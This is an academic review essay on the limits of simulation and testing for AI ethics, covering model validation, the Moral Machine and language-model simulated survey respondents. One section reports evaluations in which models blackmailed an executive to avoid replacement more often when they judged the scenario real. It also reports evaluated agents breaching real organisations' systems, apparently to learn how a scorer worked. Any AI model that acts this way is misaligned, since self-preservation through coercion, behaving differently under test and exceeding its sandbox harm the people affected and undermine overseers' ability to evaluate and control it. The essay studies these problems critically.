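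A model that fits the past may also fail later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions scientists had gone back to check. None had predicted accurately, and in several cases the modellers had tuned the model to too short a run of data. Modellers sometimes hold back part of their data to test the model, but Oreskes and colleagues observed that the model usually fails this test and the modellers then adjust it until it passes, which makes the held-back data part of the tuning. Machine-learning researchers call this mistake training on the test set.

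The logical part of this argument gives no special reason to distrust simulations because, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis in their sense. Their more useful claim is that confirmation comes in degrees, and that modellers should show how closely a model matches the world and where the match ends. Climate models have done fairly well by this standard, although the climate is an open system too. Quanta Magazine's *A 3D Model of Earth* (2025) reports that these coarse models have helped scientists reconstruct past epochs and understand how people are changing the climate. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and 14 were consistent once the researchers allowed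 for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences.

Oreskes and colleagues remark in passing that the same limits probably apply to many AI models. A pedestrian simulator has less support than a climate model, because physicists have well-tested equations for moving air and nobody has them for people on a pavement. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) point out that agreement between models, which modellers find reassuring, means little unless the models are independent of each other. By the same reasoning, a language model that behaves well towards simulated users gives its developer limited reassurance if those users were generated by another model that learned from much the same text.

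### The experimenter's regress

Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether it gave the right result. But the right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists had to decide by other means which detectors to trust.

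Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large* (1998), apply the idea to technology. Their most striking case is the Patriot missile, which American forces fired at Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. It was hard to establish even whether a warhead had exploded, and estimates of the Patriot's success ranged from about 100% to about 0%. The official figures fell as US agencies investigated more carefully. By April 1992, investigators were confident of one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. Collins and Pinch warn that these figures count only the hits that investigators could be sure of, so the true number may have been higher. Whether the Patriot succeeded also depends on what it was for, since it may have helped to keep Israel out of the war even if it hit almost nothing.

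Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, recounts the philosopher of physics Allan Franklin's reply to Collins that physicists can calibrate an instrument by feeding in a signal they already understand and seeing whether the instrument registers it. Weber's critics did this, and their detectors picked up the artificial pulses better than his. Collins answered that the check works only if an artificial pulse is enough like a real wave. Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, traced the regress back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Collins (2002) called this claim "delicious" in *The experimenter's regress as philosophical sociology*.

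In 2015, two American detectors recorded a gravitational wave from a pair of colliding black holes, and most physicists soon accepted the result. The teams had practised on fake signals that a few colleagues had secretly planted in the data. The regress can evidently delay agreement for decades without preventing it. Collins and Pinch themselves say they chose disputed cases and that most science and technology is undisputed.

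Engineers can calibrate a simulator in a similar way, by planting a known fault, such as a robot that treats wheelchair users like everyone else, and checking whether their tests detect it. This works for any fault that somebody can already name, but much less well for testing whether a norm is good. If the simulator ranks a norm first but the residents find it cruel, the norm may be bad, the simulated residents may be unrealistic, the designers may have scored the results by the wrong standard, or the real residents may be mistaken. Physicists could agree on what to plant in the data, but the parties to a moral dispute have no example of a good norm that they all accept. Collins was writing about physics, so applying his argument to norms is an inference.

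### Who trusts a model

In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) studied nuclear missile guidance through documents and interviews with people who had built the systems or argued about them. The United States tested its missiles by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands. Critics objected that in a war the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, where small differences in gravity might push them off course. Defenders replied that the two flights were similar enough. Only a war could have settled this by experiment, so people had to judge how similar the tests were to wartime use.

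MacKenzie also noticed a pattern in who doubted the accuracy figures. The engineers who produced them knew how much judgement had gone into them. People who were hostile to the missiles, or committed to a rival weapon, doubted the figures too. People who used the figures and supported the programme, but hadn't produced the figures themselves, were the most confident. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the making of the knowledge, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, says that several pieces of research suggest this pattern, but he drew the curve only schematically, so it is a hypothesis that has some cases to support it but has not been measured. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, suggests that MacKenzie's account of testing may also apply to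 AI.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's certainty trough in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modelling based on participant observation and interviews with modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She found it hard to separate producers from users, because people at several sites build each model. Someone who writes the code for clouds may use a colleague's code for the ocean. She also found, more damagingly for MacKenzie's argument, that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. One modeller told her how easily people came to say "the ocean" when they meant the simulated one.

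*A Journey into Model Land*, a more recent account from the Society for Cultural Anthropology, reports that people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong. This doesn't contradict Lahsen, since a modeller can believe that every model has flaws and still miss one in her own.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a conclusion close to Lahsen's in *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009). She argued that a simulation requires immersion, and that people immersed in it find it hard to doubt. She drew on fieldwork at MIT in the 1980s, when computers were entering the teaching of architecture, engineering and science, and on a study some twenty years later of scientists and designers, including designers of nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive tests of nuclear weapons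 in 1992, so younger weapons designers, unlike older ones, had experience only of simulations.

Weapons designers had reason to worry about this. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed designers from three laboratories and argued that part of their skill was unwritten judgement that might be lost without testing. But Turkle's evidence is mostly what professionals said about their own work and each other's, and older professionals in any field may regret the loss of skills that younger ones no longer need. Her interviews don't show that people who trusted simulations produced worse designs.

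None of the three studied machine ethicists, so applying their findings here is an inference. If the findings do carry over, the town should not rely only on the robot's designers to find its flaws. It should be most careful about the confidence of a council that has bought the robot and read a summary of the test results, because summaries seldom include the designers' doubts.

### Tests that take place in society

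Even a perfectly realistic test may have effects beyond its results. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, argue that sociologists should study these effects as well as the results. Their historical example is nuclear testing. Weeks after the first nuclear explosion in New Mexico in 1945, Kodak film began to fog. A physicist at the company traced the fogging to packing paper made from corn husks, which had picked up fallout in Indiana, some 1,300 miles from the test site. Volunteers in St. Louis later collected children's milk teeth and found four times as much radioactive strontium in the teeth of children born in 1954 as in those of children born in 1951. The survey helped bring about the test ban treaty of 1963.

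The military meant to test a weapon but also ended up testing the food supply and the public's trust in the government. Marres and Stark note that nobody had volunteered and nobody could opt out. They consider present-day tests more radical because engineers now alter social settings on purpose. Their example is the navigation app Waze, which directs most drivers around a traffic jam but sends a few into the jam to measure it. Those drivers are both users and test subjects, so engineers cannot assume that testing ends when people start using a product.

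Marres and Stark say they don't offer their examples as case studies or as tests of competing theories, so the examples don't establish how common tests within ordinary life have become. Many tests still take place apart from it, including nearly all the simulations described so far. When a trolley hits a simulated bystander on a grid, nobody gets hurt and no street changes. Marres and Stark's argument becomes relevant when somebody connects a simulation to the world, or when the system under test behaves differently because it is being tested.

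### Models that recognise an evaluation

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In 2015, US regulators announced that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving. The laboratory had measured the emissions correctly, but its results did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

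Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested even though nobody programmed them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones may do better.

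Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which models worked for a fictional firm and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked one model, Claude Opus 4, to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it had concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it had concluded that it was a test. Other differences between the runs might explain part of this gap. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) therefore changed how far models recognised an evaluation in their written reasoning, and found that such awareness reduced covert misbehaviour.

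A model with Claude Opus 4's two rates would resort to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it recognised as tests and 55.1% of the runs it took to be real. If it recognised nine tests in ten, testers would record blackmail in about 11% of runs (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1). If it met the same situation outside a test and took it to be real, the rate would be 55%. Further runs would make the testers' estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 55%. A more realistic simulation would help, but the testers would need a way to check that the model believed it was real.

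Events in 2026 also cast doubt on the belief that engineers can keep a test contained. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

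These incidents closely fit Marres and Stark's argument, although the two sociologists wrote six years earlier and the link is an inference. Neither Hugging Face nor the families of St. Louis had agreed to take part in a test. If METR is right about the scorer, the evaluation also helped produce the behaviour it recorded. But engineers could reasonably reply that these were failures of containment, and that better isolation would restore the line between test and use. The incidents don't rule this out, but they do show that engineers at two leading companies believed the line was secure when it wasn't.

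### Finding faults and certifying norms

Simulation has an obvious defence in such cases, since nobody should test whether a model will blackmail people by giving it a real executive's private correspondence. A simulated failure also does little harm, and it can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, as when Ecoffet and Lehman's agents lied to the guard and then did nothing with the lie.

A failure in simulation can be an artefact too, because the simulated pedestrians may stand where no real person would. But a failure is specific enough to check. If the simulated robot traps a wheelchair user against a particular wall, the council can measure the pavement there. Ten thousand trips without an incident are offered as evidence for a much broader claim about every street and every pedestrian, including those the modellers left out. Oreskes and colleagues similarly argued that models in the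 earth sciences can reinforce a hypothesis that has other support and show where more data are needed, but are most useful for challenging what people already believe.

Engineers can also compare a simulation's results with what happens later. In 2021, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their system driving. Whenever the system replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided the collision. This result assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. Field data have since provided better evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who also work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Outsiders may want to check the company's comparison, but it uses data from real streets, so the critics' arguments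 about simulation don't apply to it.

The criticism is therefore weakest when simulation is used to find faults, and fairly weak when people later collect field data. It is stronger when people use a simulation to predict how residents will respond to a new norm, because the norm may change the residents. Such a prediction can still help a town compare options if the town treats the result as a forecast and checks it after a few months.

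The criticism is strongest against the claim that simulation has shown a norm to be good. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies it to models that estimate the costs and benefits of climate policies, and argues that they should not guide policy decisions at all. That goes too far, since governments have to weigh costs somehow and using a model at least requires them to state their assumptions. But the weight given to each cost is still an input to the model rather than a result. Likewise, even if Waymo's crash data showed that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, a suburb would still have to decide whether the fleet may replace the buses that poorer commuters take to work.

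## Can hypothetical dilemmas or simulated people stand in for the public?

The suburb could put the question about its buses to a vote or hold public meetings. Both take months, and the commuters who most need the buses may be at work during meetings. Researchers have looked for quicker ways to find out what people want from machines. In the Moral Machine, an online game, people judge hypothetical car crashes. More recently, researchers have tried simulating the people as well, by having a language model answer as a particular resident would.

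Either method may predict what the public would say, and researchers can check its predictions by asking some members of the public. Whether the method gives the public any power over the decision depends instead on who chose the questions and what the council is required to do with the answers.

### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The player sees one picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, and clicks on the outcome she prefers. A session consists of 13 such crashes. The game went online in June 2016, and players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. The crashes varied nine factors: whether the victims were people or pets, their number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers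 or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

Most pictures mix several factors, so a single click doesn't show which one mattered. The researchers used conjoint analysis on millions of clicks to estimate the effect of each factor, averaged over the others. Players most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, so in a choice between the two they would spare the young one about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for women, the fit and people of high status.

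The 130 countries with at least 100 players fell into three groups. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in an "Eastern" group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, players distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, which is a reason not to program cars to follow those preferences.

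Awad and colleagues collected players' answers because they wanted to start a "global conversation" before cars began making ethical decisions, and they hoped governments would go on to hold inclusive public consultations. They also had a practical reason, which was that people won't buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the road if they dislike how the cars settle such dilemmas. They warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, because the players had selected themselves. In 2017, a German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues didn't say the commission was wrong, but they predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

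They also hoped that, once communities had decided what is right, machines would "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That hope goes well beyond starting a conversation, and it fits poorly with their own remark that preferences may change once cars have killed identifiable people.

### What players cannot choose

The design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi published *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017) in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading journal of science and technology studies. The article disputes a common argument for self-driving cars: they will prevent many accidents but inevitably cause some deaths, so people must accept that algorithms will decide who dies. In *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms*, a summary of this work, she calls such trade-offs false and binary. She would rather start from concern for everyone killed on the roads, now and in future, and ask how cities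 might rethink the way people get around.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, quotes JafariNaimi's three reasons for doubting that answers to such scenarios carry over to real life. She argues that real ethical situations are deeply uncertain, that a person's position in them matters, and that their consequences spread far beyond the immediate outcome. She was writing about trolley-style reasoning in general, but all three points apply to the game. Players know exactly who will die. They judge as outside observers, though in real life they might be the ones on the crossing. The game also leaves out what happens after the crash, such as the effects on victims' families or on people who then avoid the street.

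The format also limits the choice of who may be sacrificed. A player can choose to spare three elderly pedestrians or three passengers, but she can't ask why the car was going fast enough near a crossing to kill anyone. She can't reject both outcomes either, so every click records a view about who should die.

Ganesh, whose dissertation on autonomous driving appeared earlier, also objects that the debate treats ethics as a matter of how a car should behave at the moment of an unexpected accident. Participants could instead have asked what automated driving would do to urban space, public infrastructure or energy use. Ganesh doubts that a "sorting exercise" over whom to kill is responsible. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, the introduction to her later book, she argues that the game also changes the meaning of "ethical" from something people do to a statistical model that regulates a vehicle.

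Ganesh illustrates this with an artwork by Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini, an electric fan that stands between two people and must choose which of them to cool. Its owner can enter their religion, weight or education. If the fan can't decide, it sends the question to a distant online worker, who picks one and gives a reason. One worker chose the heavier person, reasoning that fat people sweat more. The worker is unaffected by the choice and makes it for two people who have no say in it.

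Most of the philosophers and engineers Ganesh interviewed told her that trolley cases were only meant to provoke thought. Jason Millar, an engineer who became an ethicist, called the Moral Machine "more behavioural economics than ethics". So the critics are partly objecting to how other people used the dilemmas.

The first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car supports Ganesh's point about timing. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix (2022) writes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the car's software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "person" and "other object", and made no provision for jaywalkers. The failure lay in decisions that engineers had made long before, including one about who could be expected on a road, and not in a choice between two victims. The Moral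 Machine could not have helped, because its scenarios always specify what is in front of the car. Roff (2018) similarly argues in *The Folly of Trolleys* that anyone who understands the mathematics of these cars will find many design choices that matter more morally than the trolley problem.

Some researchers have responded by writing more realistic scenarios. NC State University's *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (2023) describes an experiment by Dario Cecchini and colleagues that covers a more realistic range of moral challenges in traffic than life-or-death choices. This would answer the complaint that the cases are unrealistic. JafariNaimi could still object that the researchers choose the scenarios, and that none of the scenarios covers how many cars a city should have.

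The Moral Machine's team has a stronger reply, in a 2019 article by Jean-François Bonnefon and others that Ganesh quotes. They concede that trolley dilemmas lack realism but call them a simplified version of a real dilemma that "emerges at a statistical level". For example, suppose a fleet of cars overtakes cyclists many millions of times a year. If the cars pass one metre away, three cyclists and one passenger die each year, but if they pass a metre and a half away, closer to oncoming traffic, one cyclist and two passengers die. Whoever sets the distance decides how the risk is divided between cyclists and passengers, even though no car ever has to choose between two people.

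This shows that such choices do arise. But it also supports Ganesh, because somebody sets the distance in an office months before any crash, and could consider cycle lanes and lower speeds at the same time. Nyholm, a philosopher, defends the trolley comparison, arguing that even its differences from real crashes help clarify what matters. That is a good reason to discuss trolley cases, but not to count votes on them.

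### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Travis LaCroix, also a philosopher, objects to using the dilemmas to grade machines. He would object even if the scenarios were perfectly realistic, whereas JafariNaimi and Ganesh object to what the dilemmas leave out.

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring them. If the cases come from the Moral Machine, the score measures how closely a program's choices match those of the average player. LaCroix argues that researchers who treat this score as a measure of how ethical the program is are using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. They are also misusing dilemmas, which philosophers devise to bring out conflicts between theories or intuitions. A dilemma is useful for that purpose precisely when it has no agreed answer, which makes it unsuitable for marking a program right or wrong.

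LaCroix's main example is a "voting-based system" by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including three of the Moral Machine's researchers. They built a separate statistical model of the choices of each of about 1.3 million players, then combined the models into one that predicts how the players would vote on a crash none of them has seen. Awad told a journalist that the Moral Machine was meant only to describe people's preferences, but the voting system shows how easily a description becomes a rule for making decisions.

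LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) go further and argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible, partly because it would assume that moral questions have objectively correct answers. They recommend talking about values instead, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean. Their claim is too strong if it rules out every use of a test. A program that recommends running someone over to save ten seconds is faulty on almost any view of ethics. A list of such cases could expose that fault, though a program that passed them all would only have avoided some obvious mistakes.

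### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray doubted that the Moral Machine game had measured what people want. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose which of two groups a car should save, as in the game, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

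Both results can be true of the same public. Someone who thinks gender should make no difference but has to pick will follow even a slight inclination. If most people share that inclination, the survey will show a large majority, and what was only a tie-breaker will look like a principle. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the game that made people choose between black and white victims. It might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from this that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

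In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's question mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They argued that few people would have liked the third option if it had said that cars should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

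The Moral Machine's team also had unpublished data. After the 13 crashes, players could adjust a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The results of the three methods can be set side by side:

| Factor | Clicks in the game | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Commonest slider choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strongly favour the young | About 80% choose equality | Favour the young |
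| Crossing legally | Favour the law-abiding | 53.1% favour the law-abiding | Favour the law-abiding |
| Social status | Favour high status | 84.7% choose equality | Equality |
| Gender | Weakly favour women | 92.6% choose equality | Equality |
| Fitness | Weakly favour the fit | 88.8% choose equality | Equality |

The figure for age comes from Bigman and Gray's first study and the others from their second. The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. When given the option, most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and Awad and colleagues accept that the game's result for status was misleading. The serious disagreement is about age, and the sliders don't settle it because each started at a position estimated from the player's own clicks, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The wording of Bigman and Gray's first study may have pushed people the other way.

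A council that read only one team's work could therefore conclude either that the public wants cars to favour children or that it doesn't, depending on the team. Awad and colleagues allow that people may have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified" on this question. If so, the public has no settled answer for a survey to discover, and researchers help to produce an answer by how they word the question.

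### How researchers build a simulated respondent

Noothigattu's voting system included a simple substitute for each player that could only vote on crashes, whereas a language model can answer questions about almost anything. Researchers write a description, such as "a 68-year-old retired bus driver who lives alone and votes Labour", and ask the model to answer as that person would. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions that match the make-up of the population produces a simulated poll within minutes. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, and found that the simulated answers reproduced many of the patterns in the real ones. Each simulated respondent answers separately, unlike the language-model agents in the societies described earlier, which interact.

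A description of this kind fits thousands of people, who disagree with each other. Joon Sung Park and colleagues therefore based each simulated respondent on one real person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking about their lives and their views on social issues. For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the full interview transcript and had it answer surveys and tests as that person. The participants took the same surveys and tests twice, two weeks apart.

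The second round mattered because people don't always give the same answer twice. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, participants repeated their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and the simulated respondents matched those answers about 69% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.85, which is the simulations' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers they got right. Simulations based only on demographic facts scored 0.71, so the interviews helped considerably. In economic games, where people divide money or decide whether to trust a stranger, a similar score based on correlations was only 0.66.

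### How well the predictions hold up

A simulator that is often wrong about individuals can still be right about a majority. Suppose it predicts each resident's yes or no vote correctly 69% of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely for either vote. If 600 of 1,000 residents would vote for delivery robots, the simulator will almost always report a majority in favour. If 520 would, it will miss the majority about three times in ten. But a language model's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges one commuter who relies on the bus, it will probably misjudge most of the others in the same way, and a larger sample won't correct that.

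A later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, gave reason for caution. They built simulated versions of members of an American survey panel from their answers to several hundred earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their "twins", with 164 outcomes in all. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. This figure and Park's 0.85 measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But Peng's studies covered a wide range of new questions, which is closer to what a council would need.

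Peng and colleagues also found that the twins worked better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate. This is the most worrying result for the suburb, because the people whose bus routes are at stake are poorer than average. A simulated poll would probably be least reliable about the residents with the most to lose.

In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientists Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson explain why such errors may be hard to remove. They asked four language models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. The models' answers were sometimes closer to what outsiders imagine a group thinks than to what its members say. The models also "flattened" groups, giving a narrower range of answers than real members did.

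The way developers train the models contributes to both faults. Text on the internet seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns about blind people partly from what sighted people write about them. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer. Suppose 60 of the town's 100 wheelchair users want robots banned from narrow pavements and 40 want the council to widen the pavements instead. A model that always gives the most likely answer will report 100 votes for a ban, and the council won't hear about widening the pavements.

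Wang and her colleagues tried some remedies that partly helped, such as giving the model a name associated with a group instead of the group's label, or making its output more random. They tested models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may represent groups better. Their other objection is that dominant groups have a long history of speaking for marginalised ones, and a simulation can continue that history even when its answers are accurate.

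Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, who include sociologists and computer scientists, defend the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). One of them, Michael Bernstein, also worked on Park's study. They accept that simulated answers vary too little and can be biased. They add that models tend to give answers that please the person asking, may produce humanlike answers through processes unlike human thinking, and may fail in situations unlike those in their training data. They consider all these problems tractable, and think researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies and exploratory work.

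Part of their evidence comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who in 2024 had a language model predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the model did about as well on unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in its training data. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what they have read. But the experiments mostly measured how people respond to a message or a short scenario. It is harder to say whether a model can predict how people on a street will feel about robots after living with them for a year, a question that falls under the last of the problems Anthis and colleagues list.

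### Why a perfect prediction would not be enough

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), William Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human participants with language models in AI development, psychology and user research. The proposals were usually meant to save money or collect more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that the proposals conflict with the reasons for involving people, such as representing, including and understanding them. On this view, participants should be able to influence the technology being developed as well as supply data for it.

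This conflicts with Anthis's defence only when a council or a company treats simulated answers as the public's decision. A psychologist who pilots a questionnaire on a model before giving it to people doesn't deprive anyone of a say. Park's study still relied on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people.

Suppose the town buys a simulator that is never wrong. The council asks whether robots may use the short route, and 620 of 1,000 simulated residents say yes, exactly the share a referendum would have produced. The residents are still in a weaker position than if they had voted, because the council can ignore a prediction but not a binding vote. For the same reason, no country would swear in a president based on a forecast, even from a forecaster who had never been wrong.

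The residents also can't change the question. A resident at a meeting might say the real problem is the width of the pavement. The simulator could predict that too, but only if someone at the council thought to ask it what else people wanted to discuss. Residents can't easily check the result either, because anyone who suspected tampering could prove it only by holding the vote that the simulator was supposed to replace.

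Simulating the meeting as well, as a defender might propose, would still leave the residents without a discussion of their own. If the simulated residents heard each other's arguments and changed their minds, a perfect simulator would let the council know what the town would think after a good discussion. But the bus driver's actual neighbour would not have heard the reasons that persuaded the simulated one.

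Doctors already distinguish between predicting a patient's choice and letting her make it. When she is unconscious, they ask relatives what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Doctors rely on them anyway, because the patient can't answer. If she is awake, doctors have to ask her, even if a relative has always predicted her wishes correctly. By this standard, simulating the public is easiest to justify when the real public can't be consulted, as with people not yet born, although nobody could then check the simulation's accuracy.

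Consulting real people doesn't guarantee them any power either. Millions played the Moral Machine, but no manufacturer or government had to act on their answers. John Harris, another philosopher whom Nyholm discusses, argues that societies should settle life-and-death questions through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. His objection would apply equally to a representative sample and a simulated one.

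Public meetings can be unrepresentative too. Ten retired homeowners with free afternoons may dominate one, and an accurate simulation could show the council that the absent commuters disagree with them. The simulation might even be a better guide to the commuters' opinions than the meeting. But it would help them only if the council ran it, published the result and chose to act on it. If the council kept the result private, the commuters might never know that anyone had predicted their views.

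## Why do the two research communities talk past each other?

The dispute between computer scientists who simulate a town's residents and sociologists who would rather talk to them goes back about forty years. Sociologists and anthropologists were already writing about AI in the 1980s, when many people put their hopes in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human experts. Some of their complaints returned almost unchanged once research on value alignment began.

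### Fieldwork among the expert systems

The sociologist Steve Woolgar surveyed discussions of AI in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985). He found much talk of progress, wide disagreement about what the programs could do, and a narrow idea of what sociologists were competent to study. He suggested that sociologists use AI to re-examine their discipline's central assumption, that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour. Whether that assumption holds was a good question for sociologists, but it gave engineers nothing to build or repair.

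The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years among the "knowledge engineers" who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they counted solving problems and writing code as "work", but not the meetings, teaching and conversations that took up much of their day. They were similarly selective when they studied human experts. Suppose a knowledge engineer asks a doctor how she diagnoses an infection. He may write down her rules about fever and blood counts but not that she rings a friend in the laboratory to ask whether this week's cultures are reliable, so his program would lack a check she depends on.

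The builders knew that their programs failed abruptly on questions just outside the material covered, and they called this falling off the "knowledge cliff". They considered it a technical problem, but Forsythe thought the builders' unspoken assumptions about work were partly to blame. Her fieldwork could show what the builders left out, but not how much including it would have improved the programs.

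Forsythe's collected essays include a reply by James Fleck, who also came from science and technology studies, so that exchange was between two social scientists arguing about engineers. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Daniel Roy objected from the engineers' side that Forsythe's focus on knowledge engineers was too narrow. Other AI researchers had already written that any way of representing knowledge commits a program to a view of what exists and biases its conclusions.

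In a 2016 Slate article, Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, used this older sociology to argue against value alignment. He criticised Stuart Russell, who wanted machines "provably aligned with human values" and hoped they could learn most of those values from people's behaviour. Elkus cited Harry Collins, the sociologist who described the experimenter's regress and who had argued in a 1990 book that every community knows things that are difficult or impossible to put into a program. Elkus wrote that a Japanese care robot behaves acceptably only because its programmers already understand Japanese society. He thought the harder problem was deciding who should have the power to make machines obey their values, and that no algorithm would solve it.

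The argument about power has held up better than the one about tacit knowledge. A language model can write a passable Japanese letter of condolence even if none of its developers could. Collins has argued that computers won't match human performance until they are embedded in social life, and it is debatable whether training on billions of pages that people wrote for each other counts as embedding. On power, many alignment researchers now agree that somebody has to decide whose values count.

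Elkus was less fair to Russell, whom he accused of assuming that a machine should be an "artificial utilitarian". Yet he also quoted Russell's view that machines should err on the side of doing nothing when values conflict, whereas a utilitarian machine would add up the welfare at stake and act. Elkus also admitted that social scientists were unlikely to settle whose values should count.

### What counts as a result

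Suppose a town gives two researchers a year to study its delivery robots. An engineer develops a routing method that blocks 30% fewer pedestrians. An ethnographer spends the year with couriers, wheelchair users and council staff, and writes an account of how "disturbance" got its definition in the robots' reward function. Colleagues in each researcher's own field would recognise the work as a result, but the engineer asks what he should change because of her account, and she asks how he knows he counted the right thing.

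Engineers don't all want the same kind of result either. In a 2015 article on two university AI laboratories, the sociologist Steve Hoffman described how their members managed a tension between scientific understanding and usable technology. An ethnographer who offered them a better understanding of AI would have found some of them more receptive than others.

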